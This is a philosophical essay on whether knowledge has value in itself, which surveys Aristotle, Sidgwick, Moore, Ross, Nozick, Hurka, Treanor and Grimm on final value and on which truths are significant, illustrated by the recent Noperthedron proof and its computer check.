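# Is Knowledge Valuable in Itself? The Dispute over Pure Research and What AI Research Systems Should Produce

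## The question and its terms

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether knowledge is valuable in itself or only for what people can do with it. Governments, universities, charities and companies face the same question when they decide how much to spend on research that has no planned use. AI developers now face it too, because AI systems prove major theorems, such as the one about four-dimensional spheres discussed in GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

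A recent result in geometry illustrates the question. In the late 1600s Prince Rupert of the Rhine won a bet that a cube could pass through a hole in another cube of the same size. A solid has "Rupert's property" if a copy of it fits through a straight hole cut through it. Mathematicians found the property in one solid after another, and in 2017 researchers conjectured that every convex polyhedron (a solid with flat faces and no dents) has it. Steininger and Yurkevich (2025), in *A convex polyhedron without Rupert's property*, disproved the conjecture by constructing the Noperthedron, a solid with 90 corners and 152 faces that lacks the property.

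Quanta Magazine's *First Shape Found That Can't Pass Through Itself* (2025) explains that the proof depends on shadows. If a solid can pass through its copy, then in some pair of positions the shadow of one fits inside the shadow of the other. Steininger and Yurkevich had to rule out infinitely many pairs of positions, which no computer can check one at a time, so they divided the range into about 18 million small blocks and excluded each block as a whole. Where one shadow stuck out well beyond the other, they calculated how far the solids would have to turn before it no longer did, and excluded all positions reached by smaller turns. Where the two solids lay in almost the same position, they used three corners at the edge of the shadow, arranged so that any small turn pushes at least one of them outward.

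The only use Quanta mentions for the shape is as a pencil holder, which an admirer of the work 3D-printed. Steininger works for Austria's statistics office and Yurkevich for a transport systems company. Both left academia, and they work on unsolved problems together because they enjoy it. Tom Murphy, a Google software engineer who has built and tested hundreds of millions of shapes in his free time, also pursues the problem "for its own sake." So far the theorem has led mainly to more mathematics. Enthusiasts have rewritten the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the check takes about five minutes on a 16-core machine, according to Reservoir's *Noperthedron*. *A stellated tetrahedron that is probably not Rupert* (2026) starts from another question with no use in view, namely which polyhedron without the property is the simplest.

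What is such a theorem worth? The people who proved it enjoyed finding it, and geometers can stop trying to prove a false conjecture. Someone who thinks that only use counts will add the chance that the method one day helps with a practical problem, and nothing else. Someone who thinks that knowledge is good in itself will also count the fact that people now know a truth about space that nobody knew before, even if nothing further comes of it.

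### Knowledge, understanding and research

Almost all epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, hold that knowing something takes more than believing it and being right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* gives the example of two baseball fans who both believe, correctly, that the Yankees are a good team. Steve believes it because he likes their pinstriped uniforms, and Yolanda because she has studied their statistics. Yolanda knows that the team is good, while Steve only has a true belief. On the usual account, a true belief counts as knowledge only if it rests on good grounds and isn't true by luck.

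In discussions of research, "knowledge" also covers the results that a community has published and checked, whether or not anybody has them in mind. This second sense can cause confusion, because a person may value somebody's knowing a theorem but see no value in a proof that nobody reads.

Understanding is a grasp of why something is so and how it connects with other things. A reader who trusts the news about the Noperthedron knows that it cannot pass through a copy of itself. A reader who has followed the argument about shadows also understands part of the reason, and can answer questions the news reports do not cover. One such question is why the proof does not apply to the rhombicosidodecahedron, a solid with 62 faces that is a leading candidate for a second such shape. Some of its shadows lack the three suitable corners that the proof needs.

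Pure research, or basic research, aims to find out how something works, with no particular application in view. Applied research aims at a stated practical result. The distinction is about the researchers' aims and does not settle what their results are worth. Pure research sometimes turns out to be useful, and an applied project can turn up something that people are glad to know for its own sake. People can also defend pure research on purely practical grounds.

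### Two distinctions about value

Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake. Instrumental value is the value it has because of what it brings about. Cash has only instrumental value, since it is good only for what it can buy. Health has both kinds, because a healthy person can do more, and most people would want to be healthy even if it brought them nothing else.

Instrumental value depends on final value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this with a chain of questions that starts with why it is good to help people in need. One can answer that it is good for their needs to be met, and then that meeting them brings pleasure, but eventually the answer has to be that something just is good. People in the dispute over research rarely deny that knowledge is useful, but they disagree about where the chain may end. If someone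 asks why it is good to know about the Noperthedron, one side accepts "it just is" as an answer, while the other wants a further answer, such as that the knowledge gives pleasure or will help an engineer.

People who call knowledge "intrinsically valuable" in a debate about funding usually mean that it has final value. Strictly, though, a thing has intrinsic value if its value comes from its own nature, and extrinsic value if its value comes from some other source. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1996) argued that philosophers had confused this distinction with the one between ends and means. "Intrinsic and instrumental good should not be treated as correlatives," she wrote.

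The standard example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, suggests that the pen now has value for its own sake, so that "the world is richer for the existence of the pen". An identical pen without that history would have no such value. If Kagan is right, the value of Lincoln's pen is final but also extrinsic, because it comes from the pen's history, and even from its past usefulness. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, discuss similar cases, including a dress that belonged to Princess Diana and a wilderness that is valuable because humans have left it alone.

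Tucker argues in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* that most of these examples fail. The pen matters because it helped bring about something good, so its value derives from the value of that good thing. On each of the three main accounts of final value, derivative value cannot be final. Tucker would call the pen's value sentimental. A defender might reply that its value does not derive *only* from other good things. Tucker answers that this makes the test too loose, since the value of an ordinary knife also depends partly on its shape and the laws of nature, and nobody thinks a knife's usefulness is a final value.

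The argument bears on knowledge because knowing is a relation to the world. Whether a belief is true depends on facts outside the believer's head, so the value of knowing can hardly be intrinsic in the strict sense, though it could still be final. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* reports that the philosopher Berit Brogaard uses the possibility of extrinsic final value to argue that a true belief may gain value from how someone came by it. Tucker's objection seems to threaten that proposal if the added value comes from an intellectual ability that is itself good, but it does not threaten the simpler claim that knowing a fact is good because it connects a mind to how things are. The fact that the Noperthedron cannot pass through its copy is neither good nor bad, so the value of knowing it does not come from any value in the fact. A defender of pure research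 needs only final value, whatever its source, and can leave the quarrel about the pen unsettled.

Korsgaard reached extrinsic final value differently, arguing that a thing can be good as an end because somebody cares about it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that "source of value" is ambiguous. It may mean the features that make a thing good, or whatever explains why those features make it good. In chess, the position on the board makes a move legal, and the players' conventions explain why it does. Similarly, theorems might have value only because people are curious, but the features that make a particular theorem good to know could still belong entirely to the theorem.

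Whether people value something is also a separate question from whether it is valuable. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, amends Korsgaard's scheme on this point. A miser values money for its own sake, though money is good only for what it buys, and penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone discovered its powers. Murphy's devotion to Rupert's problem is evidence that he values the answer as an end, but he could be making the miser's mistake. The Noperthedron has no known use, but it could still have instrumental value, as penicillin did before its powers were discovered.

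### Value as part of a whole

Something has constitutive value if it is part of what a good thing consists in. It can be good in this way without being an end on its own or a means to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) contrasts causing something with amounting to it. A gift of money may cause someone pleasure, while the pleasure may be part of that person's happiness. James (2022) gives the example of the reindeer of the Saami, an indigenous people of northern Europe. The reindeer play a part in the Saami's cultural identity, and if that identity contributes to their well-being, the reindeer have value as part of it.

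Knowledge may be good in the same way. Steininger told Quanta that he and Yurkevich had just had pizza together and had "talked about math almost the whole time". It would be odd to call the mathematics a means to their friendship, since talking about it is a large part of what they do together. Someone who thinks understanding is part of a good life applies the same idea more widely. On this view, knowledge is more than a tool, as defenders of pure research hold, but its value depends on the lives it enters, as sceptics hold. A truth that nobody ever takes in would then seem to have little value.

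For convenience, philosophers often classify constitutive value as a kind of instrumental value. The difference matters in decisions about research, because anyone who wants a tool for a job should switch to a cheaper one that works as well, whereas a part of a good life cannot be replaced in that way.

### Whether it is good, how much, and who pays

Much confusion in the debate comes from treating three questions as one: whether knowledge is good in itself, how much its intrinsic value matters compared with other goods, and who should pay for it.

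Philosophers speak of *pro tanto* value, meaning value "to that extent", which other considerations can outweigh. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Roger, who goes to hospital with a dislocated shoulder, catches meningitis in the waiting room and suffers brain damage. The visit was bad for him overall, but the mended shoulder still counts in its favour. Knowledge can likewise be good in itself and still matter less than a vaccine. The philosopher William Frankena included knowledge and understanding in one of the longest lists of things that are good in themselves, along with health, pleasure, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace and many others, but a funder cannot learn from the list how these goods rank.

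Whether knowledge is valuable in itself is a separate question from whether the state should pay for it. A taxpayer might think the world is better for containing the Noperthedron proof, even if no use ever comes of it, and still oppose spending public money on finding the next such shape. She might reason that taxes come from people who do not share her interest, and that Steininger, Yurkevich and Murphy pursued the problem outside academic jobs. These views are consistent, just as she can think friendship is good in itself but not the state's concern. A finance minister can also consistently regard knowledge as only a tool and still vote large sums for pure mathematics in the expectation of later uses.

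The argument "knowledge is good in itself, so the public should fund it" is therefore incomplete. Its defender has to add that this knowledge is worth more than whatever else the money would buy, and that taxpayers, rather than the people who want to know, should pay for it.

### Plato's question

Much of the philosophical writing on "the value of knowledge" addresses a narrower question from Plato's *Meno*, namely why people prefer knowledge to mere true belief. Socrates points out that a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa gets there just as well as one who knows the way. Plato's answer is that knowledge is more stable. He compares true beliefs to the statues of Daedalus, which would run away unless someone tied them down. A traveller who knows the way will keep going when the road seems to bend in the wrong direction, while one who merely believes may turn back. Critics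 reply that a dogmatist's beliefs can be even more stable.

Plato compared knowledge with true opinion, which are two ways of being right about the same thing. The dispute over pure research is about whether being right is any better than having no idea when nobody will ever act on the answer. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2021) lists why knowledge is valuable and why it is more valuable than true opinion as separate questions. A person could accept Plato's practical answer and still take either side about the Noperthedron.

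## Arguments that knowledge is good in itself

Most philosophers who argue that knowledge has final value are arguing against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. A hedonist may value knowledge highly, but only for the pleasure it brings or the pain it prevents.

### Aristotle on the desire to know

Aristotle's *Metaphysics* begins, "All men by nature desire to know." His evidence is that people enjoy using their senses, especially sight, even when they do not plan to act. He adds that people first turned to philosophy out of wonder, when they already had nearly all the necessities of life, so they cannot have been looking for something useful.

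These remarks can be turned into an argument that knowledge is good in itself. Its premises are that people desire knowledge by nature, that they desire it for its own sake, and that whatever people naturally desire for its own sake is good in itself.

The desire for knowledge in the first premise is selective. The philosopher Chase Wrenn, in *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, observes that nobody wants to know whether the number of blades of grass in his back yard is prime. A defender of Aristotle could reply that people desire some kinds of knowledge, but then the argument supports the value of only those kinds.

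A hedonist will question the second premise. Aristotle's own evidence is that people enjoy perceiving and finding out, so perhaps the enjoyment is what they are after. But someone who did not care about the answer to a problem would hardly enjoy finding it. Henry Sidgwick, himself a hedonist, concedes in *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874) that many important pleasures come only to people who want something other than pleasure.

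The third premise is the weakest, since people can be wrong about what is good as an end, as misers are about money. The philosopher W. D. Ross argues in his lecture *The Nature of Goodness* that nobody can approve of a thing without thinking it worthy of approval. If so, curious people at least *believe* that knowledge is worth having. Their belief is some evidence that it is, though they could all be wrong.

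### The hedonist account of why people prize truth

Sidgwick rejected the view that knowledge is good in itself, but he understood it unusually exactly. He grants that a man may prefer knowing the truth to relying on comfortable fictions, even when the truth is more painful and he expects no later benefit from it. Sidgwick argues that this man must want a relation between his mind and something outside it, not just a conscious state. If the man learned afterwards that what he took for the truth was false, he would think he had chosen wrongly, even though the discovery would not change how the experience had felt.

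Sidgwick allows that one could define "conscious life" widely enough to include such relations, and then count knowing the truth as an end alongside happiness, but he declines to do so for three reasons.

He appeals first to the reader's judgment. He thinks that when we "sit down in a cool hour", a phrase he takes from Bishop Joseph Butler, we can justify the importance of truth only by its contribution to the happiness of beings that can feel. He then appeals to common opinion, which in his view honours knowledge roughly in proportion to its usefulness. He takes a broad view of usefulness. Knowledge that has long been useless may turn out to have a use, and one field may help us understand another that seems unrelated. Even a branch of science with no such prospects gives the inquirer "the refined and innocent pleasures of curiosity" and keeps up habits of mind that are likely to produce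 useful results elsewhere. When even these benefits seem slight, he says, people start to complain of wasted effort. He adds that when Victorians argued over whether experiments on live animals were legitimate, both sides appealed to happiness and suffering.

The second appeal proves less than Sidgwick wanted, and he admits that it cannot be "completely cogent", because several cultivated people do judge knowledge to be an end apart from pleasure. The dispute over animal experiments fits the opposing view equally well, since someone who gives knowledge a modest final value would also talk mainly about suffering when animals are in pain.

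Sidgwick's last reason is practical. Anyone who recognises several final goods needs a common standard for comparing them, for example to decide how much pain a piece of knowledge is worth, and he could not find or construct one. The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka replies, in a survey of theories of value, that the facts about value may not be simple, and that a theory should not ignore values that seem compelling just to be tidier. This is a fair reply, but it gives no method for choosing between two research projects.

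Hedonism allows researchers to seek truth without always thinking about happiness. Sidgwick holds that seeking truth for its own sake is "indirectly and secondarily" rational, because people who do so gain happiness both from what they find and from the search. A hedonist could therefore be glad that Steininger and Yurkevich cared only about the polyhedron.

### Moore's isolation test

In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore complained that Sidgwick had not put the question to his readers fairly. Sidgwick had asked whether the relation between a mind and its object is desirable apart from consciousness, and had answered that it is not. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, a principle he called organic unity. The relation might therefore be worthless alone and still make a conscious state better when the two go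 together.

Moore proposed testing whether a thing is good in itself by imagining it existing quite alone and asking whether its existence would be good. This sets aside its usefulness. In a later chapter, *The Ideal*, he applies the method to true belief. He imagines a single person who spends eternity contemplating beautiful scenery and enjoying the company of admirable people, all of them unreal. The illusion is complete and permanent, so the person is never disappointed. Moore compares this with a universe in which the scenery and the people exist just as the person believes. He judges the first universe much worse, partly because the person's belief is false.

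An obvious objection is that the second universe contains more good things, including real scenery and, more importantly, real people with lives of their own, and that these might account for the whole difference. Moore therefore adds another case, in which the beautiful objects exist but the person merely imagines them, without believing that they exist. All the goods outside the person's mind are present in this case. Moore still thinks this person's state is inferior to that of someone who contemplates the same objects and truly believes that they are real, so true belief must add something.

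A hedonist can refuse to share these judgments, and Moore has no further argument. He says the decision "must rest with our reflective judgment". His method is also hard to apply to knowledge, because nobody can imagine knowledge existing alone, without someone who knows and something for them to know. Moore can only compare larger situations with and without knowledge, and it takes care to make sure they differ in nothing else.

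Moore's conclusion is also more modest than many defenders of pure research would like. In *The Ideal*, he says knowledge has "little or no value by itself" but is an essential part of the highest goods, which he took to be personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty. Someone enjoying a landscape has an appropriate feeling and an awareness of the landscape's beautiful qualities. Either alone is worth little, but together they are worth a great deal, and a true belief that the landscape is real adds far more value to the whole than the belief would have alone. Moore thought most knowledge matters chiefly as a means.

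On this view, a geometer who sees beauty in the argument about shadows may be in a very good state of mind, and knowing that the argument is sound contributes much of that state's value. Someone who has only memorised that the Noperthedron lacks Rupert's property has almost nothing of final value.

### Ross's two worlds

Ross concluded that exactly four kinds of thing are good in themselves: virtue, pleasure, the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous, and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) reports that Ross spent little time on hedonism because he thought it obvious that pleasure is not the only good.

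In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross argued that knowledge is good in itself by comparing two states of the universe. The two contain equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, and pleasure goes to the virtuous to the same extent in both, but in one, people understand the nature and laws of the universe far better. Ross thought nobody could doubt that the state with more understanding is better. Since the two are alike in every other good, the understanding must make the difference.

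The benefits of knowledge that Sidgwick lists (future uses, the pleasures of curiosity and good habits of mind) do not give a hedonist a reason to prefer either world. They matter to a hedonist only through the pleasure they produce or the pain they prevent, and Ross stipulates that the balance of pleasure and pain is the same in both worlds. A hedonist therefore has to say that the two worlds are equally good and explain why the first seems better.

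A hedonist can easily extend Sidgwick's view to explain this as habit, though Sidgwick himself does not. Understanding nearly always brings some benefit in the end, so people learn to value it, and they keep valuing it even when a philosopher stipulates a case in which it brings none. Misers come to love money in much the same way. Wrenn also thinks people would probably care about truth for its own sake even if it had no value of its own, so their caring is poor evidence that it has any.

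This weakens Ross's argument without refuting it. If people would judge the first world better whether or not understanding has final value, their judgment is little evidence either way. The habit explanation, however, predicts that people will feel most strongly about the knowledge that most regularly serves their happiness, such as where the shops are and when the trains leave. But Ross's comparison is most persuasive when the extra knowledge concerns the laws of nature, and it loses its appeal when the extra knowledge is only of things like train times. A hedonist can answer that general laws have turned out to be the most useful knowledge. That answer is plausible for electricity, but less so for the early history of the universe, knowledge of which also seems to make Ross's first world better.

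Hedonists also cannot reject all reflective judgments about value, because Sidgwick's "cool hour" argument for hedonism relies on one. If habit can distort the judgment that understanding is good, a theory can also distort the judgment that only pleasure is good.

Desire raises a further doubt about Ross's comparison. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross ranked knowledge above pleasure only where it fulfils, to some extent, a desire for knowledge. People in the first world presumably wanted to understand the universe and succeeded, while people in the second may have wanted to and failed. Someone who thinks the good consists in getting what one wants can therefore prefer the first world without giving knowledge any special value. To rule this out, we have to imagine that nobody in either world is curious. It is then much less obvious that the first world is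 better, because its people understand a great deal that they never wanted to understand. The comparison therefore best supports the value of understanding that somebody wanted.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that stimulates the brain to produce any experience a person chooses, such as writing a great novel. The person floats in a tank, believing the experience is real. If nothing mattered except how life feels from the inside, a lifetime on a well-programmed machine would be ideal. Most people who think about it do not want to plug in. If they are right, something besides experience matters, and contact with reality is the natural candidate.

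People might have other reasons for refusing to plug into the machine. Nozick asks them to set aside practical worries about it, but they may still be attached to the life they have. Reversing the case tests this. Suppose you learn that your whole life so far has taken place on the machine, and that you may leave for a real life you know nothing about. If you would hesitate, your reluctance to plug in may have come less from caring about reality than from not wanting to lose what is familiar.

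A second objection is that the experience machine defeats hedonism without showing that knowledge is valuable. As Hurka explains in his survey, a theory on which the good is whatever a person desires also implies that plugging in is bad for people who do not want to. But it implies that plugging in is best for people who do want to. Anyone who thinks these people would also be missing something has to hold that real knowledge, achievement or attachment is good whether or not a person desires it.

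The machine also takes away several things at once. Hurka names two in the first of his Uehiro Lectures, given in Oxford in March 2024. The user has false beliefs, especially about their place in the world, and achieves none of the goals they seem to achieve. One way to separate these is to imagine a machine that keeps telling its users that nothing around them is real. These users are not deceived, but most people would still think their lives sadly lacking, so part of the reaction to the original machine cannot be about knowledge.

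Pure mathematics makes the difficulty sharper. Suppose that the machine shows a user a valid proof that the Noperthedron cannot pass through a hole in a copy of itself, and the user follows every step. The paper and the desk are illusions, but the user really does know the theorem, because the proof is valid wherever the user is. If life on the machine is still a poor one, the reason is not a lack of mathematical knowledge.

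The user of Nozick's experience machine and Moore's solitary dreamer both have false beliefs, so their cases suggest that it is bad to be deceived about one's own situation. Most decisions about pure research are about reducing mere ignorance, like that of someone who has never heard of the Noperthedron. Ross's comparison bears on those decisions more directly, because the people in his second world need not believe anything false.

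### Truths it is better not to know

Some critics of final value point out that true beliefs can do harm. Wrenn discusses two cases from the philosopher Stephen Stich. A dying person's last days might be much more pleasant if they did not believe these were their last. A traveller whose plane is going to crash would be better off with a false belief about when it leaves. One might argue from such cases that truth is not good in itself, because if it were, believing the truth would be better whatever else was at stake.

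Wrenn rejects the argument, although he himself doubts that truth has intrinsic value. The argument treats *intrinsic* value as if it were *overriding* value, which nothing can outweigh. If truth is good in itself, its value is still only *pro tanto*, like that of Roger's mended shoulder, and in the traveller's case the loss of a life outweighs it. Stich's cases show only that the value of truth is limited, which no sensible defender denies.

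Wrenn tests the value of truth with "pointless" truths, which give us nothing to gain or lose except the truth itself. Whether his lawn has a prime number of blades of grass is presumably one of them. If truth is good in itself, it should be good to know even this, but people's complete indifference suggests it isn't. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig answers that people ignore the lawn because they have limited time and more pressing concerns. He thinks a mind without those limits would be better for knowing everything, which fits the religious tradition that God is all-knowing. The philosopher Michael Lynch similarly holds that it would be good to believe all truths if doing so had no drawbacks.

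Wrenn illustrates the case for truth's intrinsic value by imagining two beings, one that knows every truth and one that knows every truth except the pointless ones. The first does seem better in a way. But Wrenn calls this "the merest quantum of value", since we notice it only when knowing the truth has no downside and competes with no other good. It gives no reason to give up any other good for truth alone. He concludes that if truth is intrinsically good at all, it is the least of the intrinsic goods, and that the best explanation is that it has no intrinsic value. He does not think people should therefore stop caring about truth for its own sake.

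Wrenn argues only against the value of true belief taken alone, which limits what his argument shows. Learning how many blades of grass there are does very little to improve a mind that already knows everything important, but the people in Ross's first world have gained an understanding of how the universe works, not a set of separate facts. Truth might also resemble the cognitions that Moore thought had almost no value alone but great value in the right combination.

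### Hurka's account of knowledge as a whole

Hurka develops this possibility in his first Uehiro Lecture. He assumes that knowledge is good and tries to explain how it could be worth more than the things that make it up. He says he has offered nothing to convince anyone who denies that knowledge is good.

Hurka starts from the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. In his view, a mere belief has no value of its own. It gains value from being true, because the mind then matches the world, and from being justified, because the believer has responded rationally to evidence. Hurka tentatively ranks justification above truth. He thinks a scientist who examines the evidence carefully and arrives at a false theory has done better than one who has no evidence and happens to be right.

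Justified true belief is not always knowledge, as the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 with cases like this one. You have good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and you infer that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Your belief is true and justified, but it is not knowledge, because your evidence is about Jones and the belief's truth depends on Brown.

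Hurka thinks that when this connection is missing, some value is missing too. He illustrates this with Moore's principle, on which two things worth five units each may together be worth fifteen, rather than ten, when a certain relation joins them. In knowledge, the relation is that the facts that make the belief true also help explain why the believer has a justification for it. When you see a sheep in a field, the sheep causes the visual experience that is your evidence. In Gettier's case, Brown's being in Barcelona doesn't help explain your evidence.

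Whether a true belief is knowledge depends partly on the direction of explanation. Hurka considers a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random. Whenever you read it, an angel who wants you to be right quickly changes the room's temperature to match. Your beliefs about the temperature are always true, but you do not know the temperature, because the reading explains the temperature rather than the temperature explaining the reading.

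The account also distinguishes cases with identical odds. If you hold one of a thousand lottery tickets and have not heard the result, you do not know that you lost, however likely it is. But if you drop a bag down a rubbish chute where one bag in a thousand gets stuck, and yours lands, you know that it reached the bottom. You saw the bag go in, and its going in caused it to land, whereas your belief about the lottery rests on statistics that have no connection with the draw.

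Some philosophers would explain the value of knowledge more simply, as the value of achieving something, in this case reaching the truth through one's own ability. Hurka objects that the value of knowledge and the size of the achievement vary independently. Learning a great scientific law from a book is hardly an achievement, but he thinks the law is well worth knowing because knowledge is more valuable the more it explains. Finding out how many blades of grass a lawn had a hundred years ago would be a great achievement, but the knowledge would be trivial. An achievement also changes the world to fit a goal in the mind, while knowledge requires the mind to fit the world.

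As Joseph Moore (2024) notes in *Event Summary*, a report on the lectures, Hurka's account needs further conditions for some awkward cases. In one, you see a white, furry animal and conclude that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a sheepdog, but a sheep is hidden behind it, and the dog is there only because it followed the sheep. The sheep helps explain your evidence, yet you do not know it is there. Hurka adds that, to know something, you must also be right, with good reason, about roughly how the facts led to your evidence. He leaves open whether the connection between truth and justification contributes most of the value of knowledge or only a little, so his account shows how knowledge could be much better than true belief, but not that it is.

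### Why a reliable thermometer is not enough

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer has any evidence. Hurka points out that a good thermometer is reliable in the same sense, and he does not think the world is "any or much better" for containing reliable thermometers. He concludes that justification can contribute final value only if it consists in believing something *because* of the evidence for it, which is an exercise of reason.

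A reliabilist can object that a thermometer lacks beliefs as well as evidence, and either lack could explain why its accuracy is worth so little. A fairer comparison uses a believer without evidence, like the man in a thought experiment by the philosopher Keith Lehrer. A device in the man's head gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature, but he has no idea why he has them. He is at least a little better informed than a thermometer, but someone who works out the temperature from the evidence seems to be in a better state than he is. This supports Hurka's view that the response to evidence matters in its own right.

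Hurka's account implies that knowledge needs a knower, though he does not discuss the question. He treats truth and justification as properties of beliefs, and a book or a database has no beliefs. An unread result in an archive is therefore at most a source of knowledge for a future reader. Sidgwick would agree because he thought nothing is desirable unless it has some relation to conscious life, and Moore because he held that even a beautiful object has negligible value compared with somebody's awareness of it.

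The computer check of the Noperthedron proof illustrates the difference. A program that accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones is reliable in the way a thermometer is, and on Hurka's view its five-minute run adds little final value by itself. A person who believes the theorem because the program accepted the proof has excellent evidence. The program accepted the proof because the proof is valid, so this person knows the theorem, even without having followed the argument about shadows.

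Hurka's conditions do not require the knower to be human, and he says that a believer can respond to evidence without consciously reasoning about it. A machine that really had beliefs, and held them because of the evidence, would seem to meet these conditions. They do not address whether the machine would also have to be conscious, but Sidgwick and Moore both held that nothing of much value exists where there is no consciousness.

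## Which truths are worth knowing

Even someone who accepts that knowledge is good in itself needs a way to tell which knowledge is worth pursuing. Nobody thinks a geologist should spend a career measuring the gaps between grains of sand on a beach, although each measurement would add a new truth. A truth's significance is whatever makes it more worth knowing than another. Philosophers disagree about whether significance depends on the truths themselves or on the people who want to know them.

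### The argument from trivial truths

In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, Treanor (2012) imagines two doors. Behind one is the truth that two particular grains of sand are a certain number of millimetres apart. Behind the other is the truth that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. An inquirer who can open only one door should clearly choose the second. Both statements are true, so, the argument goes, something other than truth must make the one about stars better.

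Philosophers have offered many versions of this argument. Michael DePaul compares a well-established scientific theory, together with all the evidence for it, with an equal number of beliefs about simple sums and one's own passing thoughts. William Alston remarks that if people only wanted more truths, they could do no better than memorise telephone directories. A computer that proves theorems nobody cares about would likewise only be adding more truths.

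Some critics go further and conclude that truth as such has no value in itself, as Wrenn does from the example of the blades of grass in his back yard. The choice between the doors shows at most that truth is not the only thing that matters. The stronger conclusion also requires the premise that the truth about the sand has no value at all.

Even if that premise is true, the conclusion may not follow. Pritchard (2024), in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, points out that tigers are fierce although some are tame. Similarly, truth may be the kind of thing that has final value although some truths have none. The comparison is fair, but people who know tigers can usually explain how a tame one became tame, and a defender of truth should likewise explain what the worthless truths lack.

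### How much truth a sentence holds

Treanor thinks the argument from the two doors fails because it assumes that the two sentences contain the same amount of truth. If a man called Affan has a daughter and a son, it is better to know this than to know only that he has a daughter, simply because one then knows more. Nobody would conclude from this that inquirers want something besides truth.

A sentence can contain several truths even without the word "and". Bertrand Russell noted that "Socrates is dead" combines two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now. The sentence about the sand implies that there are two objects, that each is a grain of sand, and that they lie a certain distance apart. Treanor compares measuring truth by counting sentences to measuring whisky by passing the bottle round and counting the swigs. If the sentence about stars contains more truth,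 an inquirer who wants only truth has good reason to prefer it.

Whether it does hold more depends on what an amount of truth is. Treanor, in *Truth and Epistemic Value*, compares a tourist pamphlet about Dirleton Castle in Scotland, which has 37 sentences, with the Encyclopedia Britannica. The encyclopedia obviously contains more truth, but not because it has more sentences, since an editor could rewrite all of it as one enormous sentence. In the early twentieth century, some philosophers hoped to break every statement down into the simplest possible truths, which one could then count. Treanor sees no good reason to think ordinary statements break down in this way.

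He also argues that counting would fail even if they did. One book could contain every truth the pamphlet leaves out, and another every truth the encyclopedia leaves out. The first book would contain more truth, because the pamphlet leaves out more. But if there are infinitely many truths, the two books presumably contain the same infinite number of them. The amount of truth in a book therefore cannot be the number of truths in it.

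Treanor offers no measure of his own, so nobody can check whether the sentence about stars really holds more truth than the one about sand. Critics can also repair their argument by putting behind the first door a survey that records the position of every grain on the beach. Treanor expects us to see without a measure that the encyclopedia contains more truth than the pamphlet. By the same sort of judgment, the survey, which would fill whole libraries, contains more truth than one sentence about stars, yet most inquirers would still choose the stars. A defender of Treanor could reply that the sentence about stars holds more truth because it covers every star that has ever formed. But then "amount of truth" means how much of the world a truth covers, which is close to Hurka's account of significance.

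Pritchard argues that caring about truth consists in caring about significant truths, so truth and significance are not two separate goods. Someone who would rather learn about the nature of the universe than count the spoons in a kitchen cupboard makes that choice *because* she cares about truth. He compares her to a mapmaker. A map that records one small corner of a region in great detail and leaves out the rest is worse than a rough sketch of the region's main contours.

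This is a good description of people who love truth, but it does not specify which contours are the main ones. Pritchard allows that physical, political and topographical maps of one region can all be good. A rail passenger and a mountaineer would disagree about which features matter most, and he leaves room for similar disagreement about which truths matter most.

### Puzzlement

Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, rejects Kvanvig and Lynch's view that even trivial truths are worth learning if one has the time. An immortal would have time to count 53 motes of dust on a desk, and Grimm thinks immortality would be a dreary prospect if counting them were ever worth doing for its own sake.

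He also explains how people can want some truths for their own sake and be indifferent to others. Someone may want to read *Don Quixote* for its own sake, not to pass an exam or impress anyone, and still see no value in reading the small print of a Sears catalogue. They want to read *Don Quixote* because it is funny and poignant. Similarly, a truth that someone wants for its own sake can appeal to them because of a feature that other truths lack.

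Grimm finds this feature in questions of the form "Why are things this way rather than that?" People naturally want to know why the moon is sometimes a sliver and sometimes full, and why the tide is sometimes high and sometimes low. The phone number at the top of page 12 of a directory arouses no such puzzlement. He distinguishes puzzlement from the curiosity that makes us glance at a stranger's book in a café, and he traces that curiosity to practical concerns. Gossip about who is changing jobs at universities on another planet would soon bore us, because it could not affect our lives.

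The form of a question is not enough to make its answer worth knowing. One can also ask why there are 53 motes on the desk rather than 54, and Grimm himself quotes Alston's remark that people can seek an explanation of anything. The question about the motes has the right form but puzzles nobody, presumably because nobody expected a different number. Grimm's account works only if the inquirer is puzzled, or would be on reflection, and what puzzles people depends on what they already believe and expect.

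### Hurka on generality

Hurka looks for significance in the truths themselves and in the connections between them. In his second Uehiro Lecture he recalls being asked, at a job interview at Harvard, whether it is intrinsically good to know the number of grains of sand on the beach at Coney Island. He now answers that such knowledge has some value, but so little that acquiring it will almost always keep you from doing something better.

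He could have said instead that knowledge has no value until it reaches a certain level of significance. He rejects such a threshold because, if it were set at five units of value, a thousand pieces of knowledge that would otherwise be worth 4.9 units each would together be worth nothing, while a single piece worth five would count in full.

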